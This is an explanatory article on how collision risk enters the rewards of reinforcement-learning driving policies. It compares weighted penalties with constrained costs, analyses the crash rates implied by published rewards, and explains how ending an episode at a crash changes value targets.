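# Monitoring collision risk as a separate safety objective when training driving policies by reinforcement learning

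## How a driving policy is trained and where safety enters the reward

A driving policy is the part of an automated car's software that decides how to steer, accelerate and brake. Engineers can write one by hand as a set of rules, or they can train a neural network to copy recorded human driving (imitation learning). In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error instead. It drives in a simulator, the simulator scores what happens, and a training algorithm changes the policy to raise its score.

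The reward has to cover everything the designer wants, which for a car means reaching the destination, not hitting anything, riding smoothly and obeying traffic law. These aims conflict, and most designers add them into one number with fixed weights and train the policy on that number. The total can then improve while the car crashes just as often, or more often, because extra progress can offset the penalty for extra collisions. Designers who want to know and control the crash frequency therefore have to measure it and act on it separately.

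### The basic terms, on a three-lane highway

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) in the middle lane of a three-lane highway, 40 metres behind a truck travelling at 22 metres per second. The *state* is the full description of this situation at one moment: the speeds and positions of all vehicles, the lanes and the road edges. A policy usually receives only part of the state. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026), a project of the self-driving truck company PlusAI, each simulated vehicle receives its own speed and dimensions, information about the 16 nearest vehicles, and the road geometry around it.

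An *action* is one choice of control. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) uses only 12 actions, which combine four forward and three sideways changes in acceleration. The *policy* assigns a probability to each action based on what the car observes. Behind a truck, for example, it might assign 70% to braking, 20% to moving left and 10% to carrying on.

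After each action, the simulator outputs a single number called the *reward*. Suppose the car acts ten times a second and receives a reward of 0.01 for every metre it drives. At 30 metres per second, it receives 0.03 per step. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, which here lasts 30 seconds, or 300 steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so driving at a constant 30 metres per second without incident gives a return of 9.

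Most learners also apply a *discount factor*, written γ, which gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99 per step, a reward ten seconds away is multiplied by 0.37, and the same drive is worth about 2.9 at its first step. Discounting can therefore lead a policy to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. For this reason, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in their simulator to ten seconds, so that agents with a high penalty for running a light never gained by doing so.

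Waiting until the end of an episode to judge each action would be slow and noisy, so the learner trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the future return from a given state. *Bootstrapping* means using the critic's estimate for the next state in place of the rewards not yet seen. Suppose the critic's estimate for the car's current state is 2.9. The car continues towards the truck without braking, receives a reward of 0.03, and reaches a state with an estimate of 2.4. The new estimate for the earlier state is 0.03 + 0.99 × 2.4 = 2.41, which is 0.49 lower than before, so the algorithm makes that action less likely next time. This is how a crash penalty can discourage a decision made seconds earlier. Most of the systems discussed below use one such algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also limits how much the policy can change in a single update.

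### The reward as a weighted sum

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the reward terms in driving research into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. For the highway car, a complete reward could look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Objective | Signal at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | metres driven | +0.01 |
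| Collision | 1 on contact, otherwise 0 | −20 |
| Comfort | 1 if the car brakes hard, otherwise 0 | −0.02 |
| Traffic rules | 1 if the car exceeds the speed limit, otherwise 0 | −0.05 |

The reward for a step is the sum of each signal times its weight. A step at 30 metres per second under hard braking earns 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01.

Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed add the reward terms together without explicit weights. The units then determine the weighting, since measuring progress in metres instead of kilometres makes it count a thousand times as much. Other papers set weights by hand, but the reviewers found no intuitive guidelines for choosing them, and the right balance may also differ from one manoeuvre to another. Researchers can instead estimate weights from expert driving, but this requires heavy computation and a diverse dataset. They can also avoid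 weights by ranking the objectives in strict order, but the ranking method in the review needs a hand-tuned threshold for each objective and cannot treat two objectives as equally important.

Published reward weights vary in form. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) give 1.0 for reaching the goal and subtract 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. Qiu and colleagues sum eight terms and multiply the collision penalty by a factor that changes during training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues sum nine terms and draw the reward weights at random for each simulated driver in each episode. The policy receives these weights as an input, so one network can drive cautiously or aggressively, and the user can choose the setting after training.

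The *scalarization weight* is the fixed number by which the designer multiplies one objective, here safety, before adding all objectives into a single reward. In the table it is the 20. The *scalarized return*, J, is the total weighted reward of an episode, and the learner maximizes its average. A stripped-down form is enough for most of the argument about safety. Leave out discounting, fold comfort and traffic rules into the progress term, and suppose that the car can collide at most once per episode. The penalty then takes w from every episode with a crash and nothing from the rest, so on average it takes w times the share of episodes with a crash:

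J = J_progress − w × P(collision)

With J_progress = 9, w = 20 and a crash in 1% of episodes, J is 9 − 0.2 = 8.8. This assumes that an episode has at most one collision, which is not always true. In their 2025 experiments, Cornelisse and colleagues let episodes continue after contact and penalized every collision, so P(collision) must be replaced by the expected number of collisions per episode.

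### Cost and the constrained problem

A *cost* is a signal for unsafe events that the designer keeps apart from the reward and sums separately. For the highway car it could be 1 on contact and 0 otherwise. Its expected total per episode is then simply P(collision), with no weight attached. The designer chooses a *cost limit* d, the highest expected total cost that the learner may incur, and poses a different problem:

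maximize J_progress subject to expected total cost ≤ d

Setting the limit d to 0.001 allows at most one crash per thousand episodes on average. Choosing d requires the designer to decide how many crashes are tolerable, whereas choosing the penalty weight w requires deciding how much progress would offset a crash. The decision about d is closer to what a regulator or safety engineer would ask. However, because the limit applies to an average, it does not guarantee the safety of any particular drive, and a constraint that counts only contacts has the same weaknesses as the penalty it replaces.

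### What a fixed penalty on contact leaves out

The collision term in the table is the simplest safety term in use, and Abouelazm and colleagues list a dozen papers that rely on it. It is sparse, returning zero at almost every step whatever the car is doing, so a fairly competent learner rarely receives anything else. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the same problem for their training data as a whole, which came to consist mostly of orderly driving. The critic predicted such driving well, leaving little to learn from it, so they discarded about 80% of their samples and trained on the rest, which the critic predicted less well.

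Abouelazm and colleagues first object that the collision penalty ignores severity, so a scrape at parking speed gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at full speed. Some researchers set different penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed obstacles. Another proposal scales the penalty with speed, as −x × (speed² + 0.5), where x is a constant. The penalty is then 4.5x at 2 m/s and about 900x at 30 m/s, two hundred times as much. But this formula uses only the car's own speed, so brushing a truck that moves almost as fast gets the same penalty as driving into a wall at that speed.

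The reward also ignores near misses. A car that passes the truck with ten centimetres to spare gets a safety reward of zero, the same as one that leaves three metres, and no term rewards keeping a distance. The reviewers point out that the size of the penalty has no meaning by itself, since its effect depends on the magnitude of all the other terms. They could not find an industry standard to settle the matter, because existing vehicle safety standards, such as ISO 26262, do not define safety in a form that a reward function could use.

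One proposal from a literature review is to keep a penalty for contact, graded by severity and by who is hit, and add a continuous term for risky driving. This term could be based on time to collision, the seconds until two road users touch if both keep their present speed and course. The proposal is supported by reasoning but not by an experiment, and it would add another term to a reward sum that other researchers already find too long.

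### Reinforcement learning in driving in 2025 and 2026

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CaRL* against rewards that sum many terms. They trained policies in CARLA, an open driving simulator, with an established reward that adds terms for speed, position and orientation. Some policies learned to wait at green lights for the next red, because standing still at a red light earned a steady reward for correct speed. When the researchers raised the number of samples per update from 256 to 1,024, the policy's driving score fell from 34 to 2. Their own reward is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor below one for lesser offences such as speeding, and a collision ends the episode. With that reward, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38, and a longer run on 300 million samples reached 64. The driving score combines route completion and infractions, so these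 figures show that the simple reward trains better but do not by themselves give a collision rate.

Much of the recent growth has come from *self-play*, in which copies of one policy control all the traffic and improve together. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, using no human driving data. When set to drive conservatively, their policy averaged about 3 million kilometres between incidents, but the other drivers in that test were copies of itself. On recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, where a different controller drove the other traffic, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios (0.4%). The team reviewed all 187 collisions and held the policy responsible for five. Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) report a similar collision rate on 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes, where 0.44%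 of agents collided and 99.81% reached their goal in nine-second episodes.

Industry suppliers have also adopted the method. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from the simulation software company Applied Intuition, trains policies from scratch by self-play on real maps populated with construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. Its simulator penalizes each traffic violation in the reward and also records it as a separate evaluation metric. At PlusAI, Qiu and colleagues train policies to generate realistic highway traffic for testing other systems. They penalize only the vehicle at fault in a collision, which they found important for stable training, and report 96.3% success in 512 recorded scenarios that the policy had not seen.

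Policies trained only by self-play can settle on habits that human drivers do not share, which *SPACeR* (2025) names as one of the main obstacles to real-world use. A second line of work therefore starts from human driving and uses reinforcement learning to correct it. In *RAD* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues first trained a policy on 2,000 hours of expert driving. They then fine-tuned it in photorealistic reconstructions of risky, dense traffic, alternating reinforcement learning with further imitation. On 337 held-out scenes, its collision ratio was 0.089 (about 30 scenes), compared with 0.270 (about 91 scenes) for the best imitation-only competitor. The surrounding traffic replayed its recorded motion and could not react to the car, which limits how far the result applies to real roads.

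The reward in *RAD* consists of penalties for hitting moving objects, hitting fixed ones, and straying from the expert's position or heading. It has no progress term, so the incentive to move comes from the human data. Gao and colleagues also split the critic in two, and the half that governs speed receives only the penalty for hitting moving objects. That half in effect estimates future collisions with traffic separately, much like a cost critic, but without a cost limit. When they removed that penalty from the reward, the collision ratio rose to 0.238.

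Human data can also lightly correct self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, started with a reward of just +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and added a penalty for departing from a model fitted to 30 minutes of human driving. With the penalty, the share of scenarios among replayed human traffic in which the policy caused a collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, but the share in which it left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The share of runs that reached the goal without a collision or leaving the road was 0.967 without human data and 0.968 with it, because the extra road departures offset a drop in all collisions, regardless of fault, from 2.7% to 2.0% of scenarios.

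## Why a fixed safety weight does not fix the collision rate

In that last experiment, the combined success rate barely changed while collisions fell and road departures rose. A scalarized return can hide a similar trade-off between progress and collisions. The designer sets the weight w once, before training, but the resulting collision rate also depends on how much progress the policy gains for each additional collision. That gain varies with the simulator, the traffic and the policy's current skill.

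### The weight as an exchange rate

Take the stripped-down return from above, J = J_progress − w × P(collision), and express progress as a fraction of some reference distance per episode. Suppose that w is 10 and that training could produce any of three policies (the numbers are illustrative):

| Policy | Progress | Episodes with a collision | Score at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.80 | 1.0% | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |
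| Brisk | 0.95 | 2.5% | 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 |
| Hurried | 0.97 | 2.6% | 0.97 − 0.26 = 0.71 |

With a safety weight of 10, a rise of one percentage point in the collision rate cancels out a 0.10 gain in progress. The cautious and brisk policies get the same score at this weight, although the brisk one collides two and a half times as often. Moving from the cautious policy to the hurried one raises the learner's score by 0.01, but it also raises the number of collisions over 100,000 episodes from 1,000 to 2,600. An engineer who watches only the score sees a small improvement.

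In this example, raising the weight by 10%, to w = 11, cuts the collision rate from 2.6% to 1.0%, because the cautious policy then scores 0.690 and the hurried one 0.684. But the designer could not have predicted this from the weight alone. The result depends on which policies are available, and the designer learns that only by training. If the hurried policy had covered 0.99 instead of 0.97, it would have won at w = 11 as well.

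In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this argument for deep learning in general. They say that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off, and that the resulting level of the penalized quantity is a by-product. Finding a coefficient that gives the desired level usually takes trial and error, with a full training run for each trial. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. A systematic search over coefficients needed seven runs to get within one percentage point of that target, two to bracket it and five to narrow the range.

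In another example, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none gave an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts its own weight during training (a Lagrange multiplier, explained in a later section) reached 70% with 15 of 20 settings and classified 84% of cases correctly, against 74% for the nearest fixed coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked. Neither example involves driving or reinforcement learning, where a training run takes far more computation and the measured rate is noisier.

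They also object that a fixed weight makes accountability harder. If a specification allows one crash per thousand episodes, anyone can check whether the policy complies, and relaxing the limit to two is a visible decision. Lowering w from 11 to 10 has a similar effect in the table above, but it looks like routine tuning.

### Compromises that no weight selects

Sometimes the designer cannot reach the desired rate by tuning at all. Suppose now that the available policies are these:

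| Policy | Progress | Collisions | w = 5 | w = 10 | w = 12.5 | w = 15 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.00 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.70 | 2% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Slow | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The moderate policy beats the fast one only if 0.70 − 0.02w exceeds 1.00 − 0.04w, which requires w above 15. It beats the slow one only if 0.70 − 0.02w exceeds 0.50, which requires w below 10. No weight satisfies both conditions. A designer who wants a 2% collision rate and raises the weight step by step will get 4% until w reaches 12.5 and 0% after that.

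On a graph of progress against collisions, the moderate policy lies below the straight line that joins the other two. Halfway along that line, at 2% collisions, progress is 0.75, but the moderate policy reaches only 0.70. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the general case. The Pareto front is the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Where the front curves inwards, it contains policies that no linear weighting makes optimal.

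Ramirez and colleagues prove the point with a small problem in which cos(x) is minimized for x between 0 and π/2 while sin(x) stays at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin(ε), exactly at the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty changes the problem to minimizing cos(x) + c × sin(x). For every c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and breaks the limit, and for every c above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin(x) is 0 but cos(x) is as large as it can be. No value of c gives x = arcsin(ε). Finding out in advance whether a problem has this shape requires knowing the trade-off curve around the limit, which already means solving the constrained problem.

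If the car tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the fast policy and the slow one, it averages 0.75 progress and 2% collisions, which is more progress than the moderate policy makes at the same collision rate. The designer can obtain any rate between 0% and 4% by changing the odds, but a fixed weight does not select the right mixture. At w = 12.5, the fast policy, the slow policy and every mixture of them score 0.50, so the score does not favor a 2% collision rate over any other in that range. At any other weight, either the fast or the slow policy scores highest. A 2% limit on the collision rate selects the even mixture, or the moderate policy if the designer forbids mixing. One reason to forbid mixing is that the 2% average would consist of trips with a 4% risk and trips with none, and a passenger would not know which kind they were on.

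It is not known how often driving problems have such gaps. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) provides the nearest evidence. The researchers trained a simulated car to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, with a reward of 1 for completing the turn, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every action. They varied the collision penalty between 1 and 5 and the action penalty between 0 and 0.05. Of the collision penalties they tried, 1.5 gave the safest policy that still crossed in reasonable time. With a collision penalty of 5, the car stayed where it started. They also tested an action filter, which reached combinations of speed and safety that they could not obtain by tuning the reward.

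The jump from fast to slow in the table looks like this, but it is only weak evidence for it. A finer grid of penalties might have filled some of the gap, and each learner had a limited training budget and may have missed better solutions.

### Drift under a constant weight

Even a weight that gives the right collision rate today may give a different one later. A small model shows why. Let v, between 0 (parked) and 1 (top speed), describe how hard the policy pushes. Progress is a × v, where a stands for the policy's skill at making progress. The collision rate is b × v², where b stands for how dangerous a given speed is, so it covers both the traffic and the policy's skill at avoiding others. The return is then

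J = a × v − w × b × v²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best speed, v = a / (2wb), as long as this is below 1. At that speed, the collision rate is a² / (4w²b) and the score is a² / (4wb). This score is w times the collision rate, so in this model the two rise and fall together.

With w = 20, a = 1 and b = 0.04, the learner settles at a collision rate of 1.6%. The table shows what happens if the circumstances change but the weight stays fixed. The last column gives the weight needed to hold the rate at 1%.

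| Situation | Speed | Progress | Collisions | Score | Weight for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.6% | 0.31 | 25 |
| 20% more progress at each speed | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.3% | 0.45 | 30 |
| 25% fewer collisions at each speed | 0.83 | 0.83 | 2.1% | 0.42 | 29 |
| Traffic twice as dangerous, same policy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 3.1% | 0.00 | – |
| Traffic twice as dangerous, after retraining | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.8% | 0.16 | 18 |

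When the policy gets better at making progress but no better at avoiding others, it gains more distance for each extra collision, so the learner speeds up and collisions rise by 44%. Collisions rise even when the policy gets better at avoiding them, because a given increase in speed then adds fewer collisions and the learner speeds up enough to outweigh the improvement. Once the car reaches top speed, better avoidance does reduce collisions. The exact figures depend on the assumed curves, and the effect would be smaller in a simulator with strict speed limits.

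Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) argue similarly in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that whether a given penalty discourages collisions without discouraging driving depends on how good the current policy is, and that the effective penalty would generally have to grow as the policy improves. They do not measure this, but they did ask researchers how they had chosen their rewards. All eight teams that answered had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the learned policy looked satisfactory. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then usually train the final policy for longer than the trial runs. If so, the designers have tuned the weight for a less skilled policy than the final one.

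With a fixed safety weight, the collision rate can also drift because the traffic changes. Bouton and colleagues trained ordinary reinforcement-learning policies for three versions of their intersection and tested each in 10,000 simulated runs. The collision rate was 0.63% with a single pedestrian present, 0.2% with a single car, and 0.96% with both. This comparison is only suggestive, because they trained a separate policy for each version and do not say whether the reward weights were the same. In self-play, the surrounding traffic unavoidably changes with every update of the policy.

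### The crash rates implied by published rewards

Knox and colleagues worked out what driving behavior published weights favor. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, corresponding with most of the research teams to fill in missing information. They had enough to run two tests on nine of the ten.

The tests compare three trips. In one, the car reaches its destination. In another, it drives well until it crashes halfway. In the third, it stays parked. Almost anyone would rank them in the order success, parked, crash. For each reward function, Knox and colleagues estimated the total reward of each trip, without discounting:

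| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving on turn-by-turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| City driving at a prescribed speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
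| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

In seven of the nine reward functions, a trip that ends in a crash earns more than staying parked. In most of these, the crash return is close to half the success return because the collision penalty is tiny compared with the reward for driving. The original CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre and, as Knox and colleagues record it, subtracts 0.00002 for a collision with total damage. It subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane, a hundred thousand times as much. The racing game has no collision penalty, but its creators never meant it for real roads, so this should not count against them.

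The seven rewards fail before any question of probability arises, since even a certain crash halfway beats not driving. For the two that pass, crossing the intersection and driving through a crowd, it makes sense to ask how likely a crash must be before parking becomes the better choice. The *indifference point* is the crash frequency at which the reward function values driving and staying parked equally. If p is the probability of success, it satisfies

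G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward of a trip. At that point the car completes p / (1 − p) successful trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. The distance per crash is therefore

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Consider a 10 km trip worth 10 points, of which the car has earned half when it crashes midway. Parking is worth 0 and the crash penalty is w, so the crash trip returns 5 − w. The equation becomes 10p + (1 − p)(5 − w) = 0, which gives p / (1 − p) = (w − 5) / 10. Substituting this into the distance formula, everything cancels except w:

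km per crash = ((w − 5) / 10 + 0.5) × 10 = w

A penalty of 10 therefore puts the break-even point at one crash per 10 km. At that rate, the car completes one 10 km trip for every two crashes and drives 5 km before each crash, which makes 20 km with two crashes. Moving the break-even point to one crash per 800,000 km (an assumed target) requires a penalty of 800,000. Rewarding progress only on arrival makes little difference, since it changes the break-even distance per crash from w km to w + 5 km.

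The indifference point is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. The highway car in the previous section receives 10 points per kilometre and loses 20 points per crash, so its indifference point is one crash every 2 km.

Knox and colleagues obtained 0.11 km per crash for the intersection reward and 1.02 km for the crowd reward, which uses a speed-scaled penalty like the one described earlier. (They print −515.71 as the crash return for the crowd task, but their formula gives about −2,342, and only this value leads to their result of 1.02 km.) For comparison, they estimated human crash rates from police-reported collisions among American drivers. Their worst case was a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose risk they took to be 37 times that of a sober driver of the same age. They estimated that even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving with a policy that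 crashes 2,000 times as often as this drunk teenager, which implies about 2,000 km between the teenager's crashes.

These figures are rough, because the team usually assumed a route length of 1 km where a paper gave none, and because police reports miss minor contacts that a simulator counts. Both problems are far too small to explain a factor of 2,000. The rewards also date from 2017 to 2020, and newer ones might do better, but *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) still describes the weighted sum as common practice in driving research.

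The indifference point is the crash rate at which driving stops being worthwhile, but a trained policy can be far safer than that. Under the reward of Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), an agent that hits another car once and still arrives earns 1.0 − 0.75 = 0.25, more than it would earn by standing still. Yet only 0.44% of agents collided. Agents in that simulator evidently give up little progress to avoid others, so even a weak penalty is enough. A weight that looks strict can therefore produce a higher collision rate than one that looks reckless, if agents in its environment must give up more progress to drive safely.

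### Whether a realistic penalty leaves the car parked

Knox and colleagues themselves raise an objection to a penalty of 800,000, which is that a policy needs a more lenient penalty while it is learning. At the start of training the policy drives badly. If it crashes every 5 km, it gains 1 point per kilometre and loses 160,000 on average. Even a policy that crashes once per 400,000 km has a net loss of 1 point per kilometre. Staying still scores higher than driving, so the policy learns to stop and never gathers the experience that would make it safe.

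They reply that the reward function should reflect how much risk is acceptable on the road, which does not change because the policy is still a beginner. Getting past the beginner stage is a matter for training. One way is to start from a policy that can already drive, such as one trained on human data. Another is to help the policy learn by starting with a small collision penalty, then raise it step by step to its true value so that the final goal stays the same.

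Knox and colleagues propose these ideas but leave empirical demonstration to future work. Some later systems use related techniques, such as PlusAI's changing collision penalty and the imitation stage of *RAD*, but neither shows that a policy can learn well under a penalty as large as 800,000.

In the intersection experiment of Bouton and colleagues, completing the turn was worth 1 point and a collision carried a penalty of 5, so driving breaks even with parking when one run in six ends in a collision. Their ordinary policies, trained with other weights, collided in fewer than one run in a hundred. Under this reward, such a policy would have scored about 0.94 per run before the small penalties for actions, far more than a parked car. The learner that stayed put had therefore failed to find a better behaviour. This supports the argument of Knox and colleagues that the problem lies in training,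 but it arose with a penalty only five times the reward for success, far below 800,000 times.

### Whether one number can be the right target

A rising collision rate is not always a failure, though the argument so far has treated it as one. Suppose the designer considers one percentage point of collisions exactly as bad as the loss of 0.10 of progress. Then the hurried policy, at 0.71, is better than the cautious one, at 0.70, and a learner that moves from the cautious policy to the hurried one has worked as intended. If the weight expresses the true trade-off, the scalar score is by definition the right target. Adding a limit on collisions could only leave the score the same or lower it, and a lower score means a worse car by the designer's own standard.

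Anyone who drives to work accepts some risk of a crash in return for getting there. Knox and colleagues defend trading one genuine objective against another, as long as the weights are right. Fuel cost can belong in a reward next to collisions, because a correctly weighted fuel term would have almost no effect on crashes. They suggest expressing every objective in money. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar to the people in the car, the penalty for a fatal crash should be 11.6 million times the reward for a kilometre. A supporter of a single weighted score therefore has as much reason as a supporter of a hard limit to reject the weights in the table of published rewards.

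Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* makes the broader claim that any goal can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximizing reward is enough to explain intelligence in general. In passages quoted by Vamplew and colleagues, Silver and colleagues also argue that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk, and that methods for several objectives solve special cases.

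Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is instead the special case, because a method that handles several rewards can also handle one. They add that some preferences do not fit into a single number, such as a strict ordering in which any reduction in collisions outranks any amount of progress. (With a finite list of policies, a large enough weight gives the same result, as every w above 12.5 does in the fast, moderate and slow example.) Abouelazm and colleagues (2026) point out that under a strict ordering, a car might give up substantial progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and so never move. A later section covers methods that rank objectives with some tolerance.

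Their point about unreachable compromises has less force against someone who truly values collisions at a fixed rate, because that person does not want the moderate policy that no weight selects. It matters to someone whose preference is not a weighted sum, such as a limit on crashes. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a class of goals that includes constrained problems, and shows that reward functions that stay fixed over time cannot express them. The result does not rule out a reward whose weights change during training, and several constrained methods use one.

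*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out the conditions that a person's preferences must satisfy for Sutton's claim to hold, without confirming or refuting it. This seems the right way to settle the theoretical question, but it doesn't establish whether a design team can write its preferences down. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) argues for using several reward functions in practice, one to maximize and the others to restrict what the policy may do, because most problems are easiest to specify that way.

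Vamplew and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car to argue that the trade-off between objectives should not rest on a weight that engineers pick alone. The car has to limit travel time, energy use and expected harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property. The engineers are probably neither ethicists nor lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the car once it is in use. The people who are responsible need to see which trade-offs are available. Separate objectives also help after an accident, because investigators can examine which trade-offs the policy made and what it would have done with different priorities. With a single score, they can learn only that the chosen action had the highest expected value.

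A hard limit is not always better than a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is the more natural choice when the designer wants to discourage something but has no clear threshold for it, and that a limit can draw a sharper line than the problem justifies. Collisions partly fit that description. Under a 2% limit, training does not reward reducing the collision rate from 1.9% to 0.1%, and it will favor a policy that stays at 1.9% if that policy makes slightly more progress. A penalty still rewards every collision avoided. A designer can combine the two, with a penalty that always applies and a limit that the policy must not exceed.

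### A guessed weight and an imperfect learner

The defence of the single score depends on the weight being right and the learner finding the best policy. In practice, designers mostly guess the weight and adjust it by trial and error, and training often stops short of the best policy.

Take the weight first. In the speed model with a = 1 and b = 0.04, the collision rate falls with the square of the weight, so a guess that is wrong by a factor of two can change the rate by a factor of four:

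| Weight | Progress | Collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 4.0% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 1.6% | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.4% | 0.16 |

The score J does not help a team choose among these weights. A smaller penalty subtracts less, so the policy that crashes most gets the highest score. To compare weights, the team has to look at progress and collisions separately rather than rely on J.

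Suppose the weight of 20 is right, but the learner stops slightly short of the best score, at 0.3025 instead of 0.3125. Any speed between 0.51 and 0.74 gives at least that score, and the collision rate rises from 1.1% to 2.2% across that range. The score hardly changes with speed near its maximum, while the collision rate keeps rising. Two training runs can therefore end with almost the same score even though one policy crashes twice as often.

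Regulators, insurers and other road users want to know how often the car crashes, so the difference in collision rate between the two policies matters to them. It does not matter by the designer's standard, because the single score rates the two policies almost equally, but these groups never agreed to that standard.

Large penalties also make the average return hard to measure. In the earlier example of a 10 km trip with w = 800,000, a policy that crashes once in 80,000 trips earns 10 points on almost every trip and about −800,000 when it crashes. The standard deviation per trip is about 2,800 points, so estimating the average return to within one point (one standard error) takes roughly 8 million trips, or 80 million kilometres. The learner has to detect small improvements in driving through that noise. Counting collisions separately does not solve this, because a constrained learner still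 needs those rare events to tell whether it is within its limit. This is one reason to measure risk before contact.

Constrained training also has weaknesses, several of which Ramirez and colleagues list. The learner estimates the constraint from small batches of data, so the estimate is noisy. Training can oscillate or fail to converge, and a policy that meets the limit in training may exceed it in new conditions. They respond that training with a penalty has the same noise and the same gap between training and deployment. A stated limit at least makes failure easy to recognize. If the limit is 1% and the collision rate in testing is 1.6%, the policy has failed, whereas a policy trained at w = 20 with the same rate has not violated any limit, because its reward doesn't set one.

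## What should happen to the episode when the car crashes

A crash commonly ends the episode, so the learner incurs the collision penalty and also loses the reward it would have earned by driving on. This lost reward can be several times larger than the penalty. Two teams that both set a collision penalty of 20 can therefore discourage crashes to very different degrees, depending on whether their simulators let the car continue after a crash.

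### The value update at a crash

Suppose a car earns 1 point per step for driving, acts ten times a second and uses a discount factor of 0.99. If it could drive on forever without incident, its future reward would be worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. On an ordinary step, bootstrapping gives the critic this target:

target = reward + γ × next estimate = 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100

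Then the car hits a barrier. *Termination* is the end of an episode because of an event such as a crash, after which the learner counts no further reward. In the code it is a flag, usually called "done", that equals 1 at the crash and 0 otherwise:

target = reward + γ × (1 − done) × next estimate

When the flag is 1, the second term is zero and the target is just the last reward. With a collision penalty of 20, the target is 1 − 20 = −19. If the car could have kept driving immediately after the crash, the target would have been −19 + 99 = 80. Ending the episode therefore lowers the target by 99, about five times the collision penalty.

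Bootstrapping then carries the low value back to earlier states. Ten steps before an unavoidable crash, the value is about −8, compared with 100 on a clear road.

### Crashes and time limits

Episodes also end for reasons unrelated to driving. For example, a simulator may stop every run after 300 steps to start a new scene. Such an ending is called a *truncation*, and the learner should still estimate future reward after it. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026), a method for training small racing cars, takes this distinction from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) and counts the end of data collection as a truncation.

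Treating a time limit as a crash produces a large error. If the car is driving safely at step 300, its future is worth 100, but setting the flag to 1 reduces the learner's target to 1. The critic's input usually omits the time step, so it gives the same estimate V for the same stretch of road whether 299 steps remain or none. If one step in 300 ends this way, V settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × (299/300) × V, which gives about 75. The critic therefore undervalues safe driving by a quarter, and it also undervalues the future that a crash would destroy.

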